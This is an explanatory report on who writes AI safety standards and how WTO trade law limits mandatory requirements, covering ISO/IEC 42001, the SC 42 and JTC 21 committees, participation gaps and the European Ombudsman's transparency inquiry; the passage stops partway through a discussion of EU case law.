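# Who writes AI safety standards and what trade law lets states mandate

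## Standards, regulations and trade rules: the basics

AI safety standards are documents that describe how a developer should test an AI system, manage its risks or explain it to users. Committees of outside experts write most of them, and they are voluntary until a law, contract or court makes them binding. Governments now want to place safety duties on the developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at the time), and somebody has to supply the technical detail. As members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), these governments have also accepted limits on the technical requirements they may impose on imported products.

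Suppose a country wants to require every frontier model to pass a test for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, before anyone may sell it there. A standards body, one of the country's own agencies or the developers could write the test. WTO law leaves that choice to the country, though it pushes the country towards an international standard if a relevant one exists. The country may also make the test mandatory, subject to conditions.

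### What the treaty terms mean

Most of the conditions are in the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), in force since 1995. Its Annex 1 defines a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved for general, repeated use. The document sets out rules, guidance or characteristics for products or for the ways of making them, and it is one "with which compliance is not mandatory". ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 document on how an organisation should manage its AI work, is a standard in this sense, and companies can choose whether to adopt it.

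A technical regulation sets mandatory requirements for product characteristics or their related processes and production methods. One example is the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems keep automatic logs. Whether a document is a technical regulation or a standard depends on whether compliance is mandatory, not on who wrote it. A ministry can publish a voluntary standard, and a parliament can make a private committee's text compulsory. Everyday usage is looser, as is the 1991 ISO/IEC vocabulary that the treaty's drafters borrowed from, in which a "standard" may be mandatory or voluntary.

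Conformity assessment is any procedure used, directly or indirectly, to determine whether a product meets the relevant requirements. A government laboratory does conformity assessment when it tests whether a model will help with pathogens and reports whether the answers stay below a legal threshold. The treaty's explanatory note also lists registration and approval, so licensing a model for release probably counts.

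These rules apply only to goods. Annex 1 of the TBT Agreement excludes services, and a model that customers use over the internet looks a lot like a service. According to *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021), a chapter on the TBT Agreement and new technology, products that combine the two may challenge the distinction between goods and services, and so make it unclear which WTO rules apply. To judge a mandatory release test under trade law, one must first take a position on whether the model is a good or a service.

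### Who writes standards, and who votes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most fields of industry, and its members are national standards bodies, one per country. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. IEC's *Growing participation* counts 166 countries in 2024, of which 89 are members and 77 are affiliates, developing countries that join a support programme free of charge. Each IEC member country has one vote, cast through its national committee, according to Digital Watch's *International Electrotechnical Commission*. ISO and IEC jointly run SC 42, the subcommittee that writes international AI standards.

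The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for information and communication technologies. According to ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond*, its members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. No other UN agency lets companies join, but only governments can vote. Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union*, a guide for campaigners, says membership fees make it hard for civil society to take part.

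CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization* lists 43 national bodies and committees in 34 countries as members. When CEN and CENELEC publish a European standard, every member must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones, so one European standard can replace up to 34 national ones. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, which writes the standards for the EU AI Act. Experts apply to join it through a national standards body.

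More than 900 organisations from over 60 countries take part directly in ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, without going through a national delegation. ETSI ties voting weight to size. A small firm or a university has a weight of 3, while a company with over €8 billion a year in relevant turnover has 29 and pays €162,450 a year for membership. Groups representing consumers, workers and the environment have the same formal rights as any other member, but the standard weight for an association is also 3.

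The IEEE Standards Association is the standards arm of IEEE, a professional association of engineers. It admits individuals and organisations, and in projects for organisations, each has one vote regardless of size. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency inside the Department of Commerce, with staff but no members. It publishes measurement methods and voluntary guidance. The US member of ISO is a private organisation, the American National Standards Institute.

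### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

A legislature can make a standard binding by citing it in a statute, for example by requiring developers to test models by the method in a named document. If the statute cites a dated edition, the requirement stays fixed until lawmakers amend the statute, which suits AI tests poorly. If it cites the latest edition, an unelected committee can change the law by revising the standard.

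The EU's arrangement is less strict. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request listing the legal requirements it wants a standard to cover. A committee drafts the standard, and the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat it as compliant with the matching legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. Other firms may show compliance in their own way, but they bear the burden and cost of doing so. The process is routine, since about 30% of all CEN and CENELEC standards start from a Commission request, though the first AI standard to go through it, EN 18286, came late.

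So far, this system of standards has mostly not covered frontier models. The standards that the European Commission requested for the AI Act concern high-risk AI systems and cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. For general-purpose models, the Commission has endorsed a code of practice. Like the standards, the code is voluntary, but following it gives a developer no presumption of conformity.

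A third way for a government to use a standard is through procurement, by refusing to buy from suppliers who do not meet it. European states may refer to European standards in public procurement as well as in regulation. Article 1.4 of the TBT Agreement excludes the specifications that governments write for their own purchases and leaves them to the Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds only the WTO members that have joined it. A country therefore has more freedom to require tested models for its own ministries than for its whole market.

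Even without government action, a voluntary standard becomes effectively mandatory if the main customers and insurers all demand it. A bank that licenses a model may write the standard into the contract, which puts a supplier that ignores it in breach. An insurer may charge more for cover, or refuse it, if a developer cannot produce a certificate.

When a negligence case is brought after something has gone wrong, the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. A published standard is useful evidence of what careful firms do, but it is not conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radio receivers, although such radios were not yet in general use in the trade. By the same reasoning, a developer could follow every published AI standard and still lose if the standards did not yet include a precaution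 that was plainly worth taking.

### Why frontier duties fit this system badly

Ordinary product standards cover products such as kettles. The hazards are familiar, decades of accident records show how often they occur, many firms make the product, and an inspector can test a finished one on a bench. None of these conditions holds for frontier safety obligations, which are legal duties on developers of frontier models to assess, test for, limit or report severe risks.

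The AI harms that worry governments are severe, but most have not happened. A committee has no accident record from which to derive a safe threshold, so it must judge how much risk to accept. Engineers have no special authority to make that judgement. The lack of an accident record also complicates the legal position, because the TBT Agreement requires governments to weigh the risks that non-compliance would create, and "available scientific and technical information" is among the relevant considerations. For these harms, there is little scientific evidence, and experts disagree about what it shows.

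Tests also become outdated within months. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. One made up of chemistry questions is a poor guide to the abilities of a later model that can search the literature, run software and plan an experiment by itself. Unlike a kettle, a model can also get better at passing a published test, because developers can train it on that test, deliberately or not, until a good score means little.

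An obligation on frontier AI developers may cover only a handful of companies in a few countries, and most of the people who know how to write a demanding test work for those companies or have done so. A system of national delegations also gives votes to many countries that have no such developer. Good standards are still possible, but a committee with few independent experts will find it hard to say no to the companies that employ the rest.

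The last difference is timing. Our imagined country wanted a test before sale, but some of the most important duties apply well before that: protecting a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) from theft, assessing a model before staff use it inside the company, and reporting serious incidents during training. The TBT definitions cover product characteristics and the production methods related to them. A test of what the finished model can do fits that wording well enough, but a duty to guard a data centre, or to report on a model that the developer never sells, may fall outside it. Governments would then be free of the TBT Agreement's limits on such duties, and developers would lose its protections.

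### A short map of the TBT Agreement

The main obligations on a central government, as the WTO agreement sets them out, are these:

| Subject | Articles | What a government must do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | 2.1, 5.1.1 | Treat imported products no less favourably than like products from home or from any other country |
| Necessity | 2.2, 5.1.2 | Restrict trade no more than a legitimate objective requires, and assess products no more strictly than adequate confidence requires |
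| International standards | 2.4, 5.4 | Build on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate |
| Conformity assessment | 5.2, 6.1 | Work quickly, ask only for necessary information, protect trade secrets, and accept equivalent foreign results whenever possible |
| Notification | 2.9, 5.6 | If no international standard exists or the draft departs from it, and trade may suffer significantly, notify other members early and take their comments into account |

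Article 2.2's open-ended list of legitimate objectives includes national security and human health or safety. Under Article 2.5, if a government regulates for one of the listed objectives and follows the relevant international standard, its rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other members can rebut this. Governments therefore have a strong reason to want an international standard for frontier testing, and whoever writes one gains a good deal of influence over national law. How much influence depends on which documents count as international standards, and most of the law on that question comes from the WTO disputes over sardines and tuna.

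Some of the smaller provisions could matter a lot for AI. Article 2.10 allows a government facing an urgent safety or national security problem to adopt a regulation first and notify it immediately afterwards. Article 3 extends most of the duties to states and provinces, and makes the national government responsible for their compliance. When a maker changes a product that has already passed, Article 5.2.7 allows the authority to retest only as much as it needs to decide whether the product still complies. Developers revise their AI models often, and outsiders can't easily tell how much a revision has changed.

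Most disagreements never reach a formal dispute. They go to the TBT Committee, where members discuss each other's measures and can raise a specific trade concern, an objection short of litigation. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* records that members submitted 3,337 notifications in 2019, up from 3,000 the year before. The newer ones include rules on drones, autonomous vehicles and internet-connected devices. Some of the rules on 3D printers were aimed less at the safety of the machine than at what a buyer might make with it, such as a weapon. A test for dangerous capabilities in an AI model has much the same aim. The notifications suggest that governments regard rules against misuse as TBT matters, though a WTO panel might disagree.

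### Legitimacy and speed

Two tests apply to every arrangement for writing frontier safety requirements, whether the author is an ISO committee, a public agency or a group of developers.

The first is legitimacy, which here covers three questions: who drafts and who votes; whether outsiders can see drafts, comment on them and read the final text for free; and whether anyone can hold the drafters to account for a bad result. A body can do well on one and badly on another. ETSI publishes its standards free of charge but lets its largest members outvote its smallest by almost ten to one. A national agency such as NIST answers to one elected government, but foreign developers and citizens have no vote in what it writes.

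The second is speed, meaning how long it takes to go from deciding to write a requirement to having a text developers can use, and how long it takes to revise that text once models have changed. A standard that arrives after three generations of models may still help with record-keeping or risk management, but it would be close to useless as a capability test.

Consultation takes time, so the two tests conflict, though perhaps less than people assume. Under the code of good practice in Annex 3 of the WTO agreement, standards bodies should allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft, but they can shorten the period for urgent problems of safety, health or environment. Two months is tolerable even in AI. The longer delays come from finding experts, getting them to agree and taking the text through successive rounds of approval.

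## ISO/IEC 42001 and the committee that wrote it

SC 42 spent just over four years on ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work inside an organisation. It is the committee's best-known standard, and companies can hire an outside auditor to certify that they follow it. It gives a fair idea of how long an international committee needs to write an AI standard, and it shows what so many countries could agree on.

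### From proposal to publication

In October 2019, at a meeting in Tokyo, SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management system standard for AI. ISO requires committees to justify any new management system standard before they start work on it. SC 42 approved the justification study in April 2020 and the project plan that October, according to a history of SC 42 by its parent committee, the joint information technology committee ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

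A proposal for a new standard goes first to the committee's participating members, the countries that have signed up to take an active part. SC 42 gives them twelve weeks to vote, and the proposal normally comes with an outline and a nominated editor, as in the October 2024 resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024). Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and in a committee of this size at least five countries must promise to provide experts. The experts write a committee draft and revise it until the members reach consensus.

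The text then becomes a Draft International Standard and goes to every national standards body, including those with no seat on SC 42. It needs approval from at least 75% of the bodies that vote. The final draft has the same threshold, according to ISO (2023), but by then the members are voting yes or no on a finished text.

Several of the dates below come from AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), an entry in a British database of AI standards.

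| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | SC 42 sets up an advisory group | SC 42 |
| April 2020 | SC 42 approves the justification study | SC 42 |
| 26 August 2020 | Pre-draft stage begins | Participating members of SC 42 |
| October 2020 | SC 42 approves the project plan | SC 42 |
| 9 November 2022 | Draft International Standard goes out | National bodies, 75% of votes cast |
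| 6 October to 1 December 2023 | Vote on the final draft | National bodies, 75% of votes cast |
| 18 December 2023 | Publication | ISO and IEC |

The first full draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) took more than two years to write. Voting on it and dealing with the comments took another eleven months. In Britain, anyone with a free account at the national standards body could read that draft and comment until 2 January 2023. National bodies then had eight weeks to vote on the final draft, and the standard came out 17 days after voting closed.

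Official figures would understate how long the process took, because ISO's project planner counts from the date members approve the proposal. In this case, that leaves out about ten months of preparation.

OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 went out. The release did little harm to the draft because it covered policies and audits, but it would have made a capability test outdated before publication.

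Regional adoption can add more years. CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026, 27 months after its publication and with no changes to the text, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). Even so, the European Commission has refused to accept it for meeting the AI Act's requirements.

### What the standard requires

A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. ISO has long had such standards for quality and information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same clause structure. The Bureau of Indian Standards has published the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 as India's national standard, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

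A frontier developer that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must have its top management adopt an AI policy, commit the company to meeting the requirements that apply to it, and assign responsibility for the management system to named roles. The company then sets criteria for which risks it will accept. It assesses each risk by its likelihood and its possible consequences for the company, individuals and societies, and compares the result with the criteria. A separate impact assessment must cover both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. The company must repeat both assessments at planned intervals and whenever it proposes a significant change.

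Next come the controls, meaning the measures that keep a risk down. Annex A lists 38. Under them a company would, among other things:

- document where its data came from
- define how it will test a system, and by what criteria
- keep event logs, at the least while the system is in use
- plan how to tell users about incidents
- give people a way to report concerns, which according to the accompanying guidance should allow anonymity and protect them from reprisals

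The company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies each one it includes or leaves out. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The company must then audit itself at planned intervals, have top management review the results, and correct any problems.

Third-party certification is optional. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (*Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*), sets the rules for certifiers. It was published between late 2024 and September 2025, so the first certifiers had to work without it.

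ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choices that would matter most for frontier safety to the company. It sets no level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous, and it specifies no test that a developer must run. One developer could decide that any meaningful help with a pathogen is unacceptable, while another decides that some help is tolerable if the model also speeds up vaccine research. Both could be certified if they wrote their criteria down, applied them and audited the result.

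One of the Annex A controls is to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment", but the company also decides what those requirements are. If a system fails the company's own criteria, the standard does not require the company to withhold it. The guidance is that the company should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which could mean narrowing the intended use and releasing the system anyway. Climate change is one of the few specific subjects in the mandatory clauses. Every organisation must determine whether it is a relevant issue, a requirement that ISO puts in all its management system standards.

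This design makes sense for a document meant to suit any organisation, from a frontier developer to a clinic that uses AI to schedule appointments. It also helps safety somewhat, because a company that must write down its risk criteria and keep its test results creates records that a regulator or court can examine later. But the certificate is evidence only that a company follows its own rules, which may be lax. A government that made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory would still need someone to write the safety test.

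### How SC 42 works

SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat, and its only chair so far is an American, Wael William Diab, whose term lasts until the end of 2027, according to ISO. ANSI also runs the secretariat of the parent committee, JTC 1, which an ANSI nominee, Laura Lindsay, will chair from 2027 to 2029 under ISO's *Resolutions adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026).

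Five working groups do most of the drafting. They cover foundational standards (including ISO/IEC 42001), data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational methods. SC 42 also has joint working groups with other committees on subjects such as software testing, health, functional safety and finance.

The committee has grown fast. The December 2020 figures below come from ISO's website, and the later ones from ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) and *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

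| | December 2020 | September 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 31 | 40 or 45 | 49 |
| Observing members | 16 | 25 | 26 |
| Published standards and reports | 6 | 32 | 40 |
| Active projects | 22 | 44 | 61 |

The 2024 plan gives two different numbers for participating members. The following year's claim that membership grew by about 15% is consistent only with the lower number. Measured from the higher number, growth was about 7%.

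New projects in 2025 included one on reporting AI incidents and a series on testing AI systems. Most of the programme is slower and more general. The group on computational methods listed a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) for five or more years ahead. The group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 planned to assess within three years whether its existing standards might need revision.

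### Which countries are missing

Close to a hundred of the roughly 170 countries with a national body in ISO have no seat on SC 42. Of the 75 that are members, 26 are observers, which can read documents and comment but can't vote in the committee's own ballots.

Over a third of the members, or at least 25, come from developing countries, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. That label can cover India and Brazil as well as Malawi, and the committee's business plans do not give separate figures for African, Latin American or least developed countries. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists the people who hold posts with the countries that nominated them, so posts are easier to count. Convenors lead the working groups and judge when a group has reached consensus, and project editors draft the text.

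| Region | Convenors, November 2024 | Project editorships, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6 | 8 |
| China and Japan | 3 | 2 |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 0 |
| Australia | 1 | 0 |
| India | 0 | 1 |
| Africa | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 11 |

No least developed country held a post on either list. The one African convenor, from South Africa, co-led the group on language processing and came from SC 42's partner committee in that group. Britain had four of the eleven editorships. The editors' list is old and covers only reappointments, so the distribution may have improved since. But the more recent convenors' list is still heavily European.

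Members don't always attend, either. The organisers expected about half of them at the April 2026 plenary in Singapore. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) gives the expected turnout as "more than 35 national bodies".

### One country, one vote

On paper, countries vote as equals, so Rwanda's vote on a draft would count as much as that of the United States. A standard fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are against it, so SC 42's developing countries could in principle block one by voting together.

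To use that power, a country needs experts who can find the faults in a technical draft. A country that sends no experts has no part in choosing the wording, and it usually first sees the text when a vote is due. By the final draft, it can only accept or reject the whole text. Making a proposal is harder still, because it requires an editor, an outline and four other countries willing to supply experts. In October 2024, for example, SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application, with a Korean editor. The only objections came from two other wealthy countries, Germany and the United Kingdom, while Australia and Brazil abstained.

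Taking part in SC 42 requires staff time and travel. Staff time is probably the larger expense, since ISO does not pay the experts who write its standards. A company with products at stake has a reason to lend an engineer for several years, but a small ministry or a consumer group usually can't. The committee holds a plenary twice a year, typically for a week. The known hosts of its in-person meetings are Beijing, Sunnyvale in California, Dublin, Tokyo, Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles, Delhi and Singapore, none of them in Africa or Latin America. About half of the roughly 250 participants now join online, which saves the fare.

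Language also limits who can take part. ISO and IEC have three official languages, English, French and Russian. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, a 2024 Australian report from the United States Studies Centre, recommends live translation so that experts who speak other languages can join in. Outsiders also have to pay to read most of the texts. ISO charges 67 Swiss francs for the draft of one SC 42 standard, on ways to describe AI systems. It directs anyone who wants to help develop the standard to their national member, which doesn't help people whose national member has no AI committee. In 2023, however, SC 42 supported a request to make its terminology standard free.

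Some outside groups take part in the committee as liaisons, which can see documents and comment on them but cannot vote. They include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the WTO, several UN agencies and a larger number of industry bodies.

SC 42 has more than 800 experts, but there is no public count of their employers, so it is hard to establish how far companies dominate the committee. Even the list of officers gives only names and national bodies. Campaigners have made such a count for the European committee JTC 21 and found a corporate majority. SC 42 is probably similar, because the private sector leads the work of national standards bodies in many Western countries. For example, the US position on SC 42 documents comes from a committee of INCITS, a standards organisation sponsored by a technology trade association.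 Each country has a vote, but the people who decide how to cast it may mostly work for firms that the standard would affect.

### China's growing role

American and European politicians worry more about China than about these gaps. The United States Studies Centre examined more than two decades of annual reports and institutional data and found that China had become the most active participant across ISO and IEC. China held five to 17 times as many leadership positions in their technical committees as before, depending on the type of post. The United States and some other Western countries had levelled off or declined.

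One reading is strategic capture, in which the Chinese state uses technical committees to export its products and its political values. A state body, the Standards Administration of China, represents the country in ISO and IEC, and the authorities have offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send or proposals they submit. China's 2021 standards strategy also aimed to bring 85% of domestic standards into line with international ones, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because China could meet the target by adopting other countries' standards.

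The other reading is that China is catching up. The United States Studies Centre compared countries' shares of posts with several measures of innovation and concluded that China's rise mostly reflected its growing economy and innovation output. By the same comparison, OECD countries, especially European ones, had more than their share. The Centre found no capture or distortion so far but warned that the risk could emerge later.

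The two sides disagree partly about the baseline. China's advance looks alarming compared with the posts it held twenty years ago, but overdue given the size of its economy and its research. Neither comparison settles whether Chinese delegates have shaped any standard to serve the state's purposes. To find out, researchers would need to know who proposed which text and how each country voted, and ISO and IEC publish little of this. The subsidies are a reasonable concern, since paying per proposal rewards quantity. But the Australian report itself recommends that Australia and the United States give tax credits for standards work, so the difference may be one of degree.

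SC 42 is a poor example of capture by China. In late 2024 China led one of its five working groups and had one of its 13 convenors, while Americans held the chair and the secretariats of both SC 42 and its parent committee. ISO/IEC 42001 shows no obvious Chinese influence, and because it lets each organisation set its own criteria, it gives a government little to exploit.

The US has responded by taking part more rather than leaving. A national strategy in 2023 and an implementation plan in 2024 had promised incentives for companies and officials to join standards work. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in standards bodies to counter authoritarian influence. The effort also includes training for other countries. ANSI's *Broad-Based Foundational Training Workshop on International AI Standardization* (2026)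 brought participants from East Asia and the Pacific to Singapore from 15 to 17 April 2026, with speakers from the State Department and the US embassy. SC 42's plenary opened in the same city three days later.

Chinese institutions are making a similar offer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, urges that evaluation tools and standard methods become accessible to more countries. Smaller countries may gain from two powers' interest in training their experts, though each power will presumably teach its own approach.

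### Attempts to widen participation

ISO has tried for years to help newer national bodies and developing countries take part in its work. Under its twinning arrangements, an experienced national body pairs with a newer one in a committee and may share a leadership post with it. ISO and donor governments also sponsor some delegates from developing countries to attend meetings. Around the 2026 plenary, Singapore ran sessions on AI standards for other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and for national standards bodies, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

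The most prominent initiative was the International AI Standards Summit, which ISO, IEC and ITU held in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. The three organisations issued a joint statement supporting broader participation, more attention to human rights and more training for countries that lack expertise. The statement may help standards bodies ask their governments for money, but it does not change who votes or who pays for experts' time.

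The same problems came up eleven months later in Geneva, at a TBT Committee session on 10 November 2026. Participants discussed the limited resources, technical expertise and awareness that hold back developing and least developed countries, and again stressed training and capacity-building, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

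There is little evidence that any of this has changed what goes into standards. Developing countries made up just over a third of SC 42's members in both the 2024 and 2025 business plans, so recruitment has only kept up with the committee's growth. Membership is also a weak measure of influence. Better measures would be how many editors come from developing countries, how many of those countries' proposals are adopted, and how many drafts change because of their comments. The United States Studies Centre recommends that standards bodies publish such data, which would let donors check whether the delegates they sponsor become editors.

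Training in committee procedure may not be enough for frontier safety. A delegate can learn how an ISO ballot works in a three-day workshop, but can't learn in that time how to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities is any good. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation.

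## The Ombudsman's inquiry into Europe's AI standards committee

JTC 21 is about as private as SC 42, but firms that follow its standards can gain a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. A campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman about the European Commission, arguing that people who write rules with that much legal weight should work in public. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but pressed the Commission for more transparency.

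The disputed standards cover high-risk systems, such as those used in schools and workplaces, but a government that let a private committee write frontier safety rules could expect much the same complaint.

### From a report to an inquiry

The case began in January 2025 with *Bias baked in*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying. The group interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting and concluded that large technology companies dominated JTC 21. That month, in its written *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission called transparency a key principle for standards organisations and pointed to a code of conduct that chairs mention at the start of each meeting. The Commission and the group also met in person.

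In May 2025 the group asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of the committee's working groups. The group went to the Ombudsman on 16 July. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents that showed the affiliations. The group could have asked the Commission to reconsider, but did not.

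The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside that remit, so the complaint had to be about what the Commission had failed to demand of them. The group wanted the Commission to adopt rules like those for its own expert groups, under which:

- the Commission would publish the affiliations of the experts
- consultants would declare their interests and name the clients they represent
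- the minutes and working documents of committees and working groups would be public
- the Commission would do more to balance the interests represented

European Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She observed that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones, because the Commission had asked for standards that reduce risks to fundamental rights. She also challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it.

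### Two counts of one committee

The Commission answered on 12 February 2026. On the make-up of JTC 21, its reply appeared to contradict the complaint.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched 14 March 2025 |
| Who counted | A campaign group | The committee's own task group on inclusiveness |
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other online sources | Experts' own answers |
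| Experts covered | 143 | Not public |
| Result | 55% from corporations or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people described, by themselves or others, as taking part in JTC 21, and added a few from conference profiles and similar pages. It found 54 people from corporations and 24 from consultancies. The corporate representatives made up 38% of the sample, so business has a majority only if the consultants count as business. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one person each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the sample.

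The sample shows that several large firms had multiple people on the committee, which is hard to attribute to a flawed method. The sample is weaker evidence for the percentages. The Commission had put the number of experts at more than 200, so at least 57 were missing, enough to change the overall balance. The group saw no reason to think that some kinds of expert were more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online. That seems optimistic, since consultants, unlike civil servants, can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee.

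The questionnaire asked the experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. In principle this method is better because it does not depend on who has a LinkedIn profile. But the results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that requires a login, and the European Commission passed on only the phrase "more than half". Without the response rate, outsiders can't tell whether the answers represent the committee or mainly the members who care about inclusiveness.

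The two results could be compatible. In the campaigners' sample, 65 people, or 45%, came from neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, they and those 65 people would have formed a majority. Membership may also have changed between the two counts. In January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

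No official figure exists because nobody with access to the records has compiled one. The platform's membership list shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Nationality is a poor guide to employer. SC 42's American chair, for example, was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm when Corporate Europe Observatory published its report.

Even an agreed headcount would be a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee told the campaigners that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. Another expert saw people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager".

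### What outsiders can see

Under CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations, working documents should stay within the participating bodies. Members of JTC 21 can read the minutes and the list of participants. The Commission had told the campaigners that the public could not have the minutes because of data protection and copyright. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, and the two organizations' national members sell the finished standards.

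The code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal. The European Commission gave the Ombudsman the full sentence, which says that people "using information received but not included in official minutes" may not reveal "the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without prior consent. On its face, this is a rule against attributing remarks made in a meeting. The campaigners quoted only the words about identity and affiliation, which made the restriction seem broader. Some members also read it broadly, and one told the campaigners that the rules were so broad they could not even discuss who was on the committee.

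That sentence does not stop CEN and CENELEC from publishing a list of members and their employers. Data protection is a consideration, but experts could agree to publication when they join. A few national bodies, including Britain's and the Netherlands', already publish who sits on their AI committees.

JTC 21 has been more open than most standards committees. It has a public website, and in autumn 2024 its chair published a dashboard of several dozen work items, a step he described as highly unusual. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. But that newsletter, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), warns that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body.

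The public can comment on the completed draft during the public enquiry. By then the experts have settled the structure and most of the compromises, and a reader can't see which alternatives they rejected or who opposed them.

### Four funded organisations without a vote

EU law recognises that business has more money for this work than anyone else. The 2012 regulation on European standardisation provides for organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, and the EU pays for much of their work. All four follow JTC 21. The European Commission gave these yearly averages, which cover all their standards work and not only AI:

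| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on operational aspects |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness group |

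SBS holds the most powerful of these posts. Its working group drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But SBS represents small businesses, so its post is better evidence against dominance by large firms than against dominance by industry as a whole. Other civil society groups, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights, take part without a reserved place.

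The four organisations can argue in the working groups, where experts try to reach consensus, but only the national delegations can vote on a draft. Each delegation takes its position from a national committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the committee members in France, Britain and the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

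A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, while a small German firm can join only the German one. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed, so the post doesn't give Microsoft three votes, but drafting compromises and choosing when to ask questions does give the head an advantage. Companies have also paid for meetings. Microsoft hosted JTC 21's plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November.

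The grants help, but four organisations must spread roughly €4.2 million a year across everything from toys to machinery. One non-profit expert needed nine months to get access to JTC 21's documents. More than a third of the standards in development closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. The funded organisations have no automatic right to take part at ISO and IEC, so they may not see a text until others have settled most of it.

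### Are drafts part of EU law?

The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued its supplier over stone that did not meet a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the standard. The EU court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation writes it. One reason was that the Commission requests such standards, subjects the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and checks the result before publishing a reference to it.

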